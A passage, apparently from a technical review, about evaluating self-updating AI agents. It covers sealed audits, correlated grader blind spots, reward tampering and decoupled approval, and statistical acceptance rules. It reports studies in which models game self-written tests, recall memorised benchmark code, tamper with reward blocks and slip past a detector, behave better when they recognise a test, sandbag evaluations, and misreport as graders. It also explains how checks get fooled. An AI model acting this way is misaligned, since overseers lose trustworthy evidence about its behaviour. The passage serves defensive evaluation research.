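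The experiment paired each of seven models with each of five games. The self-score, from 0 to 1, was the result of the agent's own tests. The real score was the program's average over 30 hidden games, under conditions the agent never saw, such as a chance that the game would repeat the previous action. Without any protection, all 35 pairs finished with a self-score of at least 0.70, but 15 of the final programs did worse than random play.

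| Game | Random play | Human reference | Best of the seven models | Models below random play | Range of self-scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 19.1 | 1 | 0.77–1.00 |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | −16.2 | 6 | 0.83–1.00 |
| Space Invaders | 148.0 | 1,668.7 | 310.0 | 3 | 0.86–1.00 |
| Seaquest | 68.4 | 42,054.7 | 110.0 | 3 | 0.70–1.00 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307.3 | 6,951.6 | 1,572.3 | 2 | 0.81–1.00 |

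Six of the 15 results come from Pong, where the programs scored only 0.3 points below random play (−21, the lowest possible score, compared with −20.7). Another five come from Qwen3.6-Plus, which fell below random play in every game. The mismatch also occurred in a stronger model, GPT-5.5, which gave itself a perfect 1.00 in all five games while scoring −21 at Pong and 0 at Seaquest.

Guo and colleagues distinguish agents that never found a good strategy from agents that found one and then overwrote it. One DeepSeek-V4-Flash run at Breakout reached a real score of 17.6, fell to 7.5, climbed to 18.1 and finished at 12.2, while its self-score stayed near 1.00 throughout. This can happen even if the agent doesn't cheat. If it wrongly believes the paddle always responds at once, it may write both a program and a test that depend on that belief, and the program will pass that test.

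Self-written tests may explain only part of the gap. The real score was measured under altered conditions that the agents could not observe, so an outside tester with the same information might have missed some of the same failures. The experiment shows that a high self-score was poor evidence of performance in use, but it does not show how much of the error arose because the agents wrote their own tests.

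### A sealed audit

Guo and colleagues' proposed remedy is the hidden audit mentioned earlier, the Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop (SEAL). After a basic validity check, software outside the agent runs the incumbent and the candidate on hidden game instances and averages each version's scores. It then applies the acceptance rule given earlier, which rejects the candidate only if it scores clearly worse. The final score comes from different instances, so it plays no part in choosing updates.

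The design has four conditions:

- The surrounding system sets the audit's instances and game conditions, so the agent cannot choose easy ones.
- The agent cannot see the instances, conditions or scores, so it cannot tailor a candidate to them.
- The agent learns only whether the system accepted its candidate, which keeps the audit score from becoming a target.
- A candidate that clearly does worse never replaces the incumbent.

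The experiment compared SEAL with several alternatives on Breakout. One allowed the agent to edit its tests only to make them stricter. Another required each candidate to beat a trivial baseline. A third, a self-written gate, used the agent's own tests to accept or reject each candidate and kept the incumbent's code and tests after a rejection. The last was SEAL with the audit scores revealed. The table gives average real scores over three runs.

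| Model | No gate | Stricter tests only | Beat a baseline | Self-written gate | SEAL | SEAL, scores revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 6.8 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 | 8.4 | 8.1 | 13.4 | 30.0 | 28.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 12.8 | 13.5 | 11.4 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 | 9.3 | 8.5 | 7.6 | 35.1 | 12.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 | 11.7 | 7.9 | Ran out of time | 20.9 | 17.5 |
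| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 5.4 | 7.2 | 15.2 | 8.3 |

Both restrictions on self-written tests left four of the six models worse off than they were with no gate. An agent can make its tests stricter but still test the wrong situations, and a program can beat a trivial baseline but still be worse than the one it replaces.

Keeping the audit scores secret seems to have helped in this experiment. Revealing them lowered the result for five models and made no difference for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The six-model average was 21.5 with the scores sealed and 15.4 with them revealed, but Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro alone accounts for about 60% of that gap. Even with the scores revealed, five of the six models did better with the audit than with no gate. Even accept-or-reject answers reveal a little each time, which matters for the statistics of reused tests.

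Each entry averages only three runs, so some of these averages are very uncertain. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro averaged 35.1 with SEAL, but its best and worst runs were 52 points apart. Gemini-3-Flash's improvement from 7.9 to 30.0 is better supported. Its best and worst SEAL runs were about 19 points apart, but even the worst must have beaten every run without a gate.

### How much of the gain comes from keeping the incumbent

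SEAL combines an outside test with a rule that keeps the incumbent after a rejection. The self-written gate has the same rule but no outside test, so comparing the two shows what the outside test adds. The comparison above did not give every condition the same number of attempts, so Guo and colleagues ran a smaller Breakout pilot that gave each condition the same number of candidate proposals.

| Model | No gate | Self-written gate | SEAL |
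|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 12.2 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 9.9 | 17.6 | 20.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.5 | 19.9 | 22.0 |
| Average | 7.7 | 13.9 | 15.4 |

SEAL scored 7.7 points higher than no gate, and the self-written gate scored 6.2 points higher, so about 80% of the benefit appeared without any outside test. The amount of progress lost in each condition fits this explanation. Without a gate, the final program scored an average of 6.9 points below the run's best, compared with 0.5 points under the self-written gate and 0.4 under SEAL. Runs in all three conditions produced similarly good programs at some point, and the runs with gates mostly kept them.

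The larger comparison suggests the opposite. The five models that finished every condition averaged 9.8 with no gate, 9.6 with the self-written gate and 21.6 with SEAL. With the self-written gate, GPT-5.5 scored 7.2 in this comparison and 19.9 in the pilot. A difference in the number of proposals may explain part of this gap, as may chance. The pilot doesn't report how much results varied between runs, so neither comparison can settle how much the outside test adds.

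SEAL also did well in three other games, scoring higher in nine of 12 comparisons and tying in two. In the remaining one, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score at Space Invaders fell from 310 to 297. These comparisons were only against having no gate, so they also do not separate the effect of the outside test from that of keeping the incumbent.

The audit can also be wrong. In one longer run, SEAL accepted two early programs and rejected all 19 later ones. The second accepted program raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 but lowered the real score from 17.6 to 13.8. The later candidates scored between 5.7 and 8.0 on the audit, so rejecting them was probably right, but the system had stopped improving.

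The results give good reason to keep the incumbent until a candidate passes some test. The argument for keeping that test outside the agent depends more on the structure of the problem than on the results. A gate written by the agent works only while the agent's tests can distinguish better programs from worse ones, and the agent can edit those tests. If they lose that ability, the total-variation limit described earlier applies.

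### Code models that filter their own training data

In another kind of self-written gate, a model selects the data for its own next round of training. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) ran this process for five rounds with four small code models of 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. In each round, the model wrote programs, and a filter selected 5,000 of them to train the next version.

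One condition used no filter. Two used fixed outside checks, one for whether the program compiled and the other for whether it was long enough and not too repetitive. The remaining two used the model's own judgement. One kept the quarter of programs that were most predictable to the model, and the other kept the quarter that the model scored highest for quality.

Song and colleagues also prove that a self-filter can become equivalent to no filter. Let *p*(*c* | *x*) be the probability that the model writes program *c* for task *x*, and *r*(*x*, *c*) the probability that the filter accepts it. The accepted programs then have the distribution

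*q*(*c* | *x*) = *p*(*c* | *x*) *r*(*x*, *c*) / Σ<sub>*c*′</sub> *p*(*c*′ | *x*) *r*(*x*, *c*′).

If the filter accepts everything the model is likely to write with the same probability *κ*(*x*), the denominator is also *κ*(*x*). The two cancel, so *q* = *p*, and the next version trains on the same distribution as it would with no filter, whatever the acceptance rate.

The experiment only partly supports this account. Every model finished with a lower score than it started with, under every filter. But self-filtering gave three of the four models their best final score on HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems. The results for Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B were as follows.

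| Filter | HumanEval+ | MBPP+, a second set of problems | Accepted programs that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 37.2% | 58.2% | – |
| No filter, after five rounds | 4.3% | 8.2% | 33.4% |
| Compilation check, after five rounds | 9.8% | 12.7% | 89.8% |
| Model's own quality score, after five rounds | 12.2% | 7.1% | 32.0% |

The compilation check greatly increased the share of training programs that ran, but a program can run and still give the wrong answer. With another model, StarCoder2-3B, training without a filter scored higher on both benchmarks than training with either outside check. A check outside the model is therefore not necessarily a good one. These were single runs on small models, so the ranking of filters could easily change.

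The proof also fits the self-filters in the experiment only loosely, because a filter that always keeps the top quarter can't approve everything. Such a filter is equivalent to no filter only if the model's ranking stops depending on which program it is judging, and the HumanEval+ results suggest that the ranking still carried some information.

### When a separate evaluator makes the same mistakes

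Moving the evaluator out of the writable set does not guarantee that it catches the system's errors. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives a formula for the problem, based on earlier work on software reliability. For a situation *x*, let *b*(*x*) be the probability that the builder makes an error and *t*(*x*) the probability that the tester misses it. If the two are independent once *x* is fixed, the probability that an error gets through is

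E[*b*(*x*) *t*(*x*)] = E[*b*(*x*)] E[*t*(*x*)] + Cov(*b*(*x*), *t*(*x*)).

The covariance is positive when the builder tends to err in the same situations where the tester tends to miss errors.

For example, let half of all tasks be easy and half hard. On easy tasks the builder errs 2% of the time and the tester misses 10% of errors. On hard tasks the figures are 38% and 70%. The averages are 20% and 40%, so anyone who multiplied them would expect 8% of tasks to end in an undetected error. The true rate is

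0.5 × 0.02 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.38 × 0.70 = 13.4%.

Here the tester had no access to the builder, and nobody altered anything. Some tasks were simply hard for both.

Shared training data can strengthen this effect. Two models that learned from the same public code may treat the same insecure pattern as normal, so one writes it and the other approves it. Models from different companies can also share training data, descend from the same base model, or run with the same tools and prompts. Ghanem therefore treats independence as something to measure for each pair of builder and tester.

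One measure compares how often the tester misses the builder's errors with how often it misses errors planted by someone else. If it misses 60% of the builder's errors and 40% of the planted ones, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio of 1 is consistent with independence, and a higher ratio suggests that the tester and builder share blind spots. The measurement needs tasks with known errors, and engineers should repeat it whenever an update changes the builder.

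Ghanem also reviews experiments that point to such blind spots. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had coding agents based on 23 models write 48 versions of the same program. The versions often failed on the same inputs, especially where the specification was hard or ambiguous. A majority vote among three versions reduced the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. Nogueira and colleagues found that a vote among five programs from different models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs' errors had been independent.

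Language models that act as graders are also biased towards some outputs. Panickssery and colleagues found that they recognise their own outputs and rate them more favourably than human judges do. Goel and colleagues found that they favour outputs from similar models, and that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. A stronger grader may therefore make fewer mistakes overall but share more of them with the system it grades.

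Human reviewers can also lose their independence, for instance by reading the system's explanation before forming their own view. Having them judge first reduces that influence. Compilers, type checkers and proof checkers don't share a language model's tendencies, but each detects only certain kinds of error, and none can check whether a specification describes the right behavior.

A grader that resembles the system can still be useful if it is accurate enough. Suppose the grader's acceptance probability for every program is within *ε* of a reliable outside reviewer's, and the reviewer accepts at least a fraction *z* of the system's programs. Song and colleagues prove that the total variation distance between the distributions of programs the two accept is then at most *ε*/*z*. With *ε* = 0.02, the bound is 0.04 if the reviewer accepts half of the programs, but 0.4 if the reviewer accepts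 only one in 20, so small grading errors matter more when good programs are rare. The bound also requires accuracy on every program, which a few spot checks cannot establish.

### Keeping self-written tests for debugging

Tests that agents write themselves are still useful. A sealed audit that returns only "accept" or "reject" tells an agent almost nothing about why its candidate failed. The agent's own tests can show which input caused the failure and what the program did, and the agent can run them as often as needed. People also cannot rewrite a complete specification after every edit, so the agent's tests may be the only ones that cover a new feature.

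Self-written tests can also save effort by catching obvious failures before the audit runs. This is safe if passing them only qualifies a candidate for the audit. A bad self-written test could still reject a good candidate, so the agent needs to be able to correct its tests.

One workable division lets updates change the agent's tests, logs and debugging tools, and gives the evaluator its own tests, records and build tools. Errors in the agent's tests then don't put a worse version into service, provided the audit catches them. If the agent proposes that one of its tests count towards acceptance, someone outside the system can review it and add a frozen copy to a later audit. Changing the evaluator alongside the system requires separate safeguards, because each change alters the standard for every later update.

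## Collecting evidence about a frozen candidate

Even when an update cannot write to the evaluator, a tester still has to produce a score that depends almost entirely on the candidate. The tester freezes the candidate, writes down what will count as an improvement, and draws test cases that were not used to build the candidate. The tester then runs both the candidate and the incumbent on those cases. The tester also scores a copy of the system that never changes, to measure how much scores vary without an update.

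### Fixing the comparison before the results arrive

A frozen candidate needs a fingerprint, a short code computed from its files that changes if any of them does. The tester should compute it before the tests and again before installation. If the two codes match, the files being installed are the ones the tester measured. The fingerprint doesn't cover any part of the candidate that may lie outside those files. For example, if the candidate calls a language model on another company's servers, that company could replace the model during the tests, so the tester should record the model's version too.

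The tester also has to choose metrics and margins before seeing any results. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* requires an update to improve at least one main objective by a minimum useful amount, without reducing any protected ability by more than a set tolerance. A coding agent might have to fix 5% more bugs while losing no more than 2 points on security tests. The tester compares the update with the incumbent on the main objective, but with a fixed earlier version on protected abilities, because small losses could otherwise add up over successive updates.

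Choosing the metric after seeing the results makes false promotions likely. Suppose a tester looks at twenty independent metrics, and each has a 5% chance of showing an improvement when nothing has changed. The chance that at least one shows an improvement is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64%.

The same framework divides test cases into three sets: development cases, which the proposer uses freely; validation cases, which help it choose between designs; and audit cases, which are used only for the final decision about a frozen candidate. If someone uses an audit result to revise the candidate, the revised version needs new audit cases. If the result is inconclusive, showing neither the required gain nor a clear loss, the incumbent stays, and the tester can't keep adding cases until the candidate passes.

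A model may already be familiar with cases that are hidden from the proposer. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Zhipu AI, on finding flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), code that the model reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined. In some of those runs, the recalled code only supported a finding the model had already reached, so not all of them would have failed without it. Cutting off internet access does not prevent this, because the model's weights already contain the code. If the candidate and the incumbent use the same weights, both benefit from this familiarity. An update that retrains the model may increase it, so the safest cases are ones that people write after the freeze.

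Tests from one user's session tend to succeed or fail together, so counting ten of them as ten independent cases makes a result look more certain than it is. Drawing whole sessions at random and treating each as one observation avoids this.

### Running both versions on the same cases

Some cases are harder than others, and a version that happens to get the easy ones will look better. Running both versions on the same cases removes most of this luck. If *b* and *c* are the incumbent's and candidate's scores, then

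Var(*c* − *b*) = Var(*c*) + Var(*b*) − 2 Cov(*c*, *b*).

The covariance is positive when both versions find the same cases hard, so it reduces the uncertainty in the difference. Suppose 200 cases turn out like this:

| | Incumbent passes | Incumbent fails |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate passes | 130 | 20 |
| Candidate fails | 10 | 40 |

The candidate passes 75% of the 200 shared cases and the incumbent passes 70%. The standard error of this 5-point difference is about 2.7 points. It would be about 4.5 points if each version had run on its own 200 cases, and each would need nearly three times as many cases to bring it down to 2.7. The gain is less than two standard errors, so 200 shared cases are too few to be confident in it.

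An update to the procedure that generates later updates needs a longer comparison. Pu and colleagues propose running the old and new procedures from the same version with equal budgets, then comparing the resulting systems. They count total resource use separately, since a new procedure might produce better systems only because it uses more resources.

### Scoring a system that does not change

Scores also vary between runs of the same version. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in *Trace Evolution Bench*. In each run, they tested the starting agent, then gave it three rounds in which it could update its own instructions or notes. The system kept an update if success on validation tasks did not fall. After each round, they scored the current version on the same 40 coding tasks, which did not affect whether updates were kept.

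They also ran a control, an agent that was scored all four times but never updated. Its scores with DeepSeek v4 Pro were as follows.

| Run | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Change | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.5% | 67.5% | 65.0% | 60.0% | −7.5 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 62.5% | 65.0% | 62.5% | 60.0% | −2.5 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 62.5% | 62.5% | 65.0% | 52.5% | −10.0 | 12.5 |

On a separate set of office tasks, the unchanged agent's score changed by up to 17.5 points. Li and colleagues had set the model's randomness to zero for those tasks, but the hosted service's answers still varied.

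They therefore credit an update method only with its *excess*, which is its change minus the control's change in the same run. The excess must be larger than the noise band, which is the gap between the control's highest and lowest scores. In run 1, a method that builds up a playbook of advice gained 12.5 points while the control lost 7.5, so its excess was 20 points, above the noise band of 7.5.

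On coding, seven of nine method-run combinations exceeded their bands with DeepSeek v4 Pro, compared with two of nine with GLM and one of nine with MiniMax. No method exceeded its band in every run with all three models, and with DeepSeek none did so on office tasks or on queries to manufacturing data.

The control also exposed faulty baselines. One GLM run started at 5% while its control started at 72.5%, which produced an apparent excess of 70 points. Li and colleagues excluded comparisons whose starting scores differed by 10 points or more.

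The noise band is still easy to exceed. In run 1 the control started at its highest score and ended at its lowest, so any method whose own score rose at all exceeded the band. If all the scores were independent draws from one normal distribution, an update with no effect would exceed its band about one time in six. Seven out of nine is well above that rate, but the three methods in each run share a control, so one unlucky control makes all three more likely to exceed the band. Scoring both versions several times and averaging the results would give a stronger test. Alternating between the versions would also spread any drift, such as a change to the hosted model, evenly over both.

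### When a candidate can corrupt its own feedback

Repeated and paired tests reduce chance errors, but they don't help if a running candidate can alter the record of its results. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied what an agent can learn when the reward it observes may be corrupted. In one example, a household robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward. In each state *s*, the robot observes *C*<sub>*s*</sub>(*R*(*s*)), where *R*(*s*) is the true reward and *C*<sub>*s*</sub> is the sensor's effect on it in that state.

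If the corruption can take any form, the agent cannot learn the true reward. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1. For every world with true reward *R* and corruption *C*, there is a mirror world with true reward 1 − *R*(*s*) and corruption *C*<sub>*s*</sub>(1 − *x*). The agent sees the same thing in both, since

*C*<sub>*s*</sub>(1 − (1 − *R*(*s*))) = *C*<sub>*s*</sub>(*R*(*s*)).

The agent therefore acts the same way in both worlds, and its true rewards in them add up to 1 at every step. An agent that earns 0.9 per step in one world earns 0.1 in the other. Everitt and colleagues conclude that every agent's worst-case regret, the reward it loses compared with the best policy for its world, is at least half that of the worst possible agent. Similarly, a tester learns nothing from a perfect test record if the candidate could have written any record it liked.

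Reward corruption can mislead an agent even when it affects only a few states. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent observes a state's reward only while it is in that state, so no other observation can show that a high reward there is corrupt. Everitt and colleagues prove that, with as few as two corrupt states, an agent that reasons about corruption can do as badly as one that trusts every reward it observes.

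Feedback about other states solves this problem under some conditions. Suppose at most one of two states is corrupt, and the agent observes from both states that state 1 is worth 0 and state 2 is worth 1. These values must be right, because an error would require both states to be corrupt. If each state gave feedback only about its own reward, three of the four possible reward functions would still fit the observations.

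If at most *q* states are corrupt, the agent can learn a state's reward by observing it either from one state known to be safe or from more than 2*q* states. In the second case, the uncorrupted observations outnumber the corrupt ones.

For updates, the safe state corresponds to a separate machine that grades saved copies of the candidate's work. The majority vote corresponds to using several graders, at least five if a candidate might corrupt two. But the theorem assumes that every uncorrupted observer reports the truth, and graders with the same blind spots do not meet that condition.

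### Judging a different action from the one taken

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) turned this idea into a training method. A supervisor rates how good an action *k* would be in state *s*, considering its long-term consequences. This rating is the approval, *δ*(*s*, *k*), and the agent learns to choose actions with high approval.

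In the usual arrangement, the agent takes an action and receives a rating for that same action. If the action tampers with the rating, training reinforces it. Decoupled approval uses two separate draws:

1. In state *s*, the agent draws an action *a* from its current policy *π*<sub>*θ*</sub>, and independently draws a query *k* from the same policy.
2. The agent carries out *a*, which leads to a new state *s*′.
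3. The supervisor rates *k*. The agent receives *δ*(*s*, *k*) + *c*<sub>*s*′</sub>, where *c*<sub>*s*′</sub> is any distortion that the new state adds.
4. The agent updates its policy's parameters *θ* using that rating for *k*:

*θ* ← *θ* + *η* [*δ*(*s*, *k*) + *c*<sub>*s*′</sub>] ∇<sub>*θ*</sub> log *π*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*k* | *s*).

Here *η* is the step size, and the gradient points in the direction that makes *k* more likely. This is an ordinary policy-gradient update except that *k* can differ from *a*.

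The distortion cancels on average. It depends on the action taken, which is independent of the query, so the expected update (leaving out *η*) splits into two parts:

E[*δ*(*s*, *k*) ∇<sub>*θ*</sub> log *π*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*k* | *s*)] + E[*c*<sub>*s*′</sub>] · E[∇<sub>*θ*</sub> log *π*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*k* | *s*)].

The last factor is zero, because

Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *π*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*k* | *s*) ∇<sub>*θ*</sub> log *π*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*k* | *s*) = ∇<sub>*θ*</sub> Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *π*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*k* | *s*) = ∇<sub>*θ*</sub> 1 = 0.

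What remains is the update the agent would have made with honest ratings.

For example, suppose working has an approval of 1 and pressing a button has an approval of 0, but pressing the button adds 10 to whatever rating the agent receives. In ordinary training, the agent receives a rating of 1 for working and 10 for pressing. If a decoupled agent takes each action half of the time, the button adds 10 in half of all steps, whichever action the query is about. The average rating is then 6 for working and 5 for pressing, which preserves the true difference of 1.

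Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D world where the agent collects apples. The simulation stored each rating as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push or carry. An episode counted as tampering if the true and recorded feedback ever differed by more than 10. The table gives results for two learning algorithms, policy gradients and Q-learning, averaged over two training runs.

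| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
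| Training on true rewards that the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Much of the improvement came from using approval. Approval agents learn only from immediate ratings, so they gain nothing by setting up later chances to tamper. Decoupling reduced tampering by a further half to two-thirds. The 6% tampering rate that remained under policy gradients may be mostly accidental, since the agent that gained nothing by moving the blocks tampered at the same rate.

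The penalty failed even though its detector had caught every tampering episode by a separate agent. The agent that trained against the detector learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

The experiment's conditions favoured the method because the approval ratings came from a network already trained on the true rewards, which made them far more reliable than a person's would be. People may also find it hard to rate actions that the agent never took.

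The proof also assumes that the distortion is the same whichever action the query is about. Suppose the button adds 10 only to ratings of button-pressing. If the agent is equally likely to work or press the button, working gets an average rating of 1 and pressing gets 5, so training favours pressing. If the agent presses the button only 5% of the time, the average rating for pressing is 0.5, so training favours working. Uesato and colleagues suspected that decoupling could still help when such actions are rare, but they had not proved it.

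When decoupling is applied to updates, one version runs the system while the evaluator judges work that other versions produced in isolation. If the running version makes the evaluator lenient, every candidate benefits equally. Decoupling doesn't protect against an update that makes the evaluator lenient only towards that update's own work.

The 2020 agents were small networks that moved blocks in a simulated room. Another problem has since become more pressing with language models, which can learn what graders reward and act on it without tampering with anything.

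### Calibrating the evaluator for each candidate

An update can raise a candidate's marks through style alone, without improving its work. *Evidence-Governed Adoption* addresses this by checking the everyday evaluator against a slower reference procedure, such as a panel of people with a rule for settling disagreements. On a separate random sample of cases, both procedures score the candidate and the incumbent. The discrepancy is

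*W* = (everyday *c* − everyday *b*) − (reference *c* − reference *b*).

If the everyday evaluator favours the candidate by 6 points and the reference favours it by 1, *W* is 5. The acceptance rule then subtracts the average of *W*, with an allowance for its uncertainty.

The tester has to calibrate the grader against the panel again for every candidate, because a grader that was accurate for earlier versions may misjudge a new style. Using a single calibration for all candidates would require a separate argument that it covers every update the system might propose. The panelists should not know which version produced which answer, and the tester should report how often they disagree. If the panelists all make the same error, calibration will reproduce it.

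In the framework's simulation, calibration mattered when the evaluator overrated candidates enough for harmful ones to pass. Each of 3,000 simulated campaigns had ten candidates. On a 0-to-1 scale, good candidates improved performance by 0.25, harmful ones reduced it by 0.10, and the rule required evidence of a gain of at least 0.05. When the evaluator overrated candidates by 0.25, harmful ones seemed to improve performance by 0.15, and 2,997 campaigns accepted at least one of them without calibration, while none did with it. When the evaluator overrated candidates by 0.10, harmful ones seemed to have no effect, so no campaign accepted any, with or without calibration.

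However, calibration required many cases. With 5,000 audit cases and 5,000 calibration cases for each candidate and metric, the calibrated rule accepted between 53% and 76% of the good updates, depending on the overrating. With 20,000 of each, it accepted all of them. Few organisations could have people judge that many cases. Calibrating real evaluators may take fewer, because the simulation made individual discrepancies as large as the scale allows.

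Graders can also misreport deliberately. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues found that frontier models in simulated workplaces sometimes mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. A tester can catch simpler faults with little effort by giving the grader a correct solution, a wrong one and an empty one, and checking that only the correct solution passes.

### Candidates that act differently under test

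A candidate can leave the evaluator alone and still produce a misleading score by behaving better in tests than in use. Suppose a system scores *a* when it takes a task for a test and *b* when it does not. If it recognises a fraction *p* of tests and mistakes a fraction *q* of real tasks for tests, its test score exceeds its score in use by

(*p* − *q*)(*a* − *b*).

Pairing does not remove this gap unless both versions have the same one. Here is an example in which they don't:

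| | Incumbent | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Score when it suspects a test | 80 | 90 |
| Score otherwise | 70 | 60 |
| Share of tests it recognises | 30% | 80% |
| Share of real tasks it mistakes for tests | 10% | 10% |
| Average test score | 73 | 84 |
| Average score in use | 71 | 63 |

The candidate looks 11 points better when it is actually 8 points worse. Hiding the test cases stops the candidate from preparing answers, but it does not prevent this error, because a model can guess that an unfamiliar task is a test if the setting seems artificial or the temptation too convenient.

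In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, trained the model o3 to follow a specification against scheming. Its rate of covert actions (withholding or distorting relevant information) fell from 13% to 0.4%. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) acknowledges that models' growing ability to recognise tests may have affected the results. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that covert actions became more common when the researchers removed remarks about being tested from the model's reasoning, and less common when they added such remarks. Some of the measured improvement may therefore disappear outside tests.

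Models can also underperform on purpose. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes GPT-5 doing so in some evaluations to avoid losing capabilities. If an incumbent did this and an equally capable candidate did not, the candidate would look like an improvement.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studies whether training teaches models to please the grader. Trying to do the task well and trying to get a high grade lead to the same behavior while the grader rewards good work. To tell them apart, the researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could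 finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 points. Across 14 coding evaluations, the influence of the grader's supposed preferences tended to rise during training, while the influence of other people's preferences changed comparatively little. These versions came from a capabilities training run without safety training, so the rates do not describe OpenAI's released o3. But they show that further training can make a model's good behaviour depend more on the grader's supposed preferences. A hidden test set offers little protection, because such a model needs only a general idea of what graders reward.

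When an update consists of further training, the model's own answers help determine what the update does. Models sometimes choose their behaviour based on how it will affect later versions, as *training agents on the aftermath of their actions* notes, and some describe those versions as their future selves.

A model might give the expected answer instead of the one it believes is right because it reasons that this will keep training from changing its goals. Its score would then be a poor guide to how it answers when no training follows, which gives testers a reason not to use scores from training as evidence for accepting a candidate.

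Two remedies follow from the gap formula. Testers can bring *p* closer to *q* by making tests resemble real work, for example by replaying real tasks with the usual tools and interruptions. Or they can look directly for a difference between *a* and *b* by changing what the model believes about its situation. Højmark and colleagues change the belief through training, because a model may recognise a belief stated in its prompt as part of a test. GPT-5.5, for instance, treated a conflict between a grader's and a user's preferences as a test and sided with the user. But testers need access to the model's weights to use this method, and they measure altered copies instead of the frozen candidate.

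Reading the model's reasoning can also help, but it becomes less informative as the reasoning grows more elaborate. By the end of one capabilities-focused training run, OpenAI found it hard in some scenarios to tell whether the model thought it was in training or under evaluation.

Another approach is steering, which alters a model's internal activity while it runs, for instance to suppress the idea that it is being tested. gentic.news reports that a UK AI Security Institute team working with the open-weight model GLM-5 thinks Anthropic's steering experiments probably revealed real gaming of evaluations. The team still advises caution about safety claims based on steering, because steering towards unrelated ideas can also change a model's behaviour, and researchers do not yet understand why.

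None of these methods can establish that a candidate behaves the same way in use as in testing, so testers also need to compare its test results with its behaviour during a limited release.

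## Setting the acceptance rule for many successive updates

A careful test of one frozen candidate can still be wrong by chance, and a self-modifying system may run hundreds of such tests. If 200 candidates are no better than the incumbent and each has a 5% chance of passing, the system will accept ten on average. The acceptance rule therefore needs an error budget, which is the total probability of false promotion that the operators allow over the whole run. The rule divides this budget among the tests.

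### How chance gains get accepted

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) identifies three sources of false promotion: picking the best of several candidates, testing in many rounds, and building later candidates on earlier results from the same tests.

Picking the best of several candidates favours lucky ones, as the earlier example of twenty equally good candidates showed. Testing over many rounds also gives more candidates a chance to pass by luck. The Bonferroni correction, a standard remedy for both problems, divides the budget by the number of comparisons. A run of 200 rounds with eight candidates each involves up to 1,600 comparisons, so a budget of 5% leaves about 0.003% for each.

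This correction doesn't cover candidates built on earlier results. Suppose an audit consists of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and the proposer knows none of the answers. It submits 101 versions that answer at random, and learns only whether each one scored above or below half. It then reverses the answers of the versions that scored below half and builds a final version that takes the majority vote of all 101 on each question. After these reversals, each set of answers is right on about 51.3% of the audit. The final version is right on about 60% of it, but would still get 50% on new questions.

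Correcting for 102 tests sets the pass mark at about 55%, so this worthless version passes easily. The correction assumes that the proposer chose each version without information about the audit questions, but the last version contains 101 pieces of it.

### Charging for what each decision reveals

Statisticians studied this problem before self-improving agents made it pressing. *The Reusable Holdout* (Dwork et al., 2015) showed that one test set can support many questions chosen in light of earlier answers, if the answers release information in a controlled way. Blum and Hardt (2015) designed the Ladder for machine-learning competition leaderboards. It releases a score only when an entry improves significantly.

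REUSE, the method of Sun and colleagues, releases less information. The proposer learns only which candidate, if any, the system promoted. The sealed audit by Guo and colleagues has the same restriction, but REUSE also counts what these decisions reveal against the error budget.

In the random-answer example, the 101 replies of "above" or "below" can form 2<sup>101</sup> sequences, each leading to its own final version. A correction that covers all these versions, rather than only the 102 the tester scored, raises the pass mark to about 69%, so the version that scored 60% fails.

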